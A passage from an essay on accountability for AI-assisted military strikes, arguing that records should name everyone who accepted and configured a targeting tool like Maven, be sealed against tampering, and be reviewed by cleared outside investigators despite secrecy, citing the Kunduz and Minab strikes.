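A record that names only the final approver could make the crumple zone worse by concentrating blame on that person. The record should also identify who accepted the tool for use, who set its threshold and who imposed the deadline. An investigator has to look outside the system too, because even a perfect log of the Minab target in Maven might not have contained the analyst's 2019 note about the school.

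The unit shouldn't hold the only copy of the record, or be able to change it. Automatic time stamps and a sealed copy with an outside office would protect honest staff as well as investigators, and help against claims of forgery. Cohen reports that Trump suggested, without offering evidence, that an image of American missile fragments at the school might be "AI generated".

Secrecy makes accountability harder in special operations. Few people have clearance for a given mission, and many of those who do took part in it. A partner force may have supplied the target's name on condition that nobody share it, and a software company may treat its model as a trade secret. Lawmakers can see more than the public, but the Pentagon usually sets the conditions. They watched the boat video at a closed briefing, gave opposite accounts of it afterward, and couldn't show it to anyone else.

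Secrecy protects informants and methods, so an investigator can't publish the whole record. But a cleared investigator from outside the chain of command could examine all of it and release an account with the sensitive parts removed. Central Command set a precedent in special operations when it released more than 3,000 redacted pages on Kunduz within seven months of the attack. About two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account of the strike on Minab, which conventional forces carried out. Nine months after that strike, Central Command had apparently released no pages on it.
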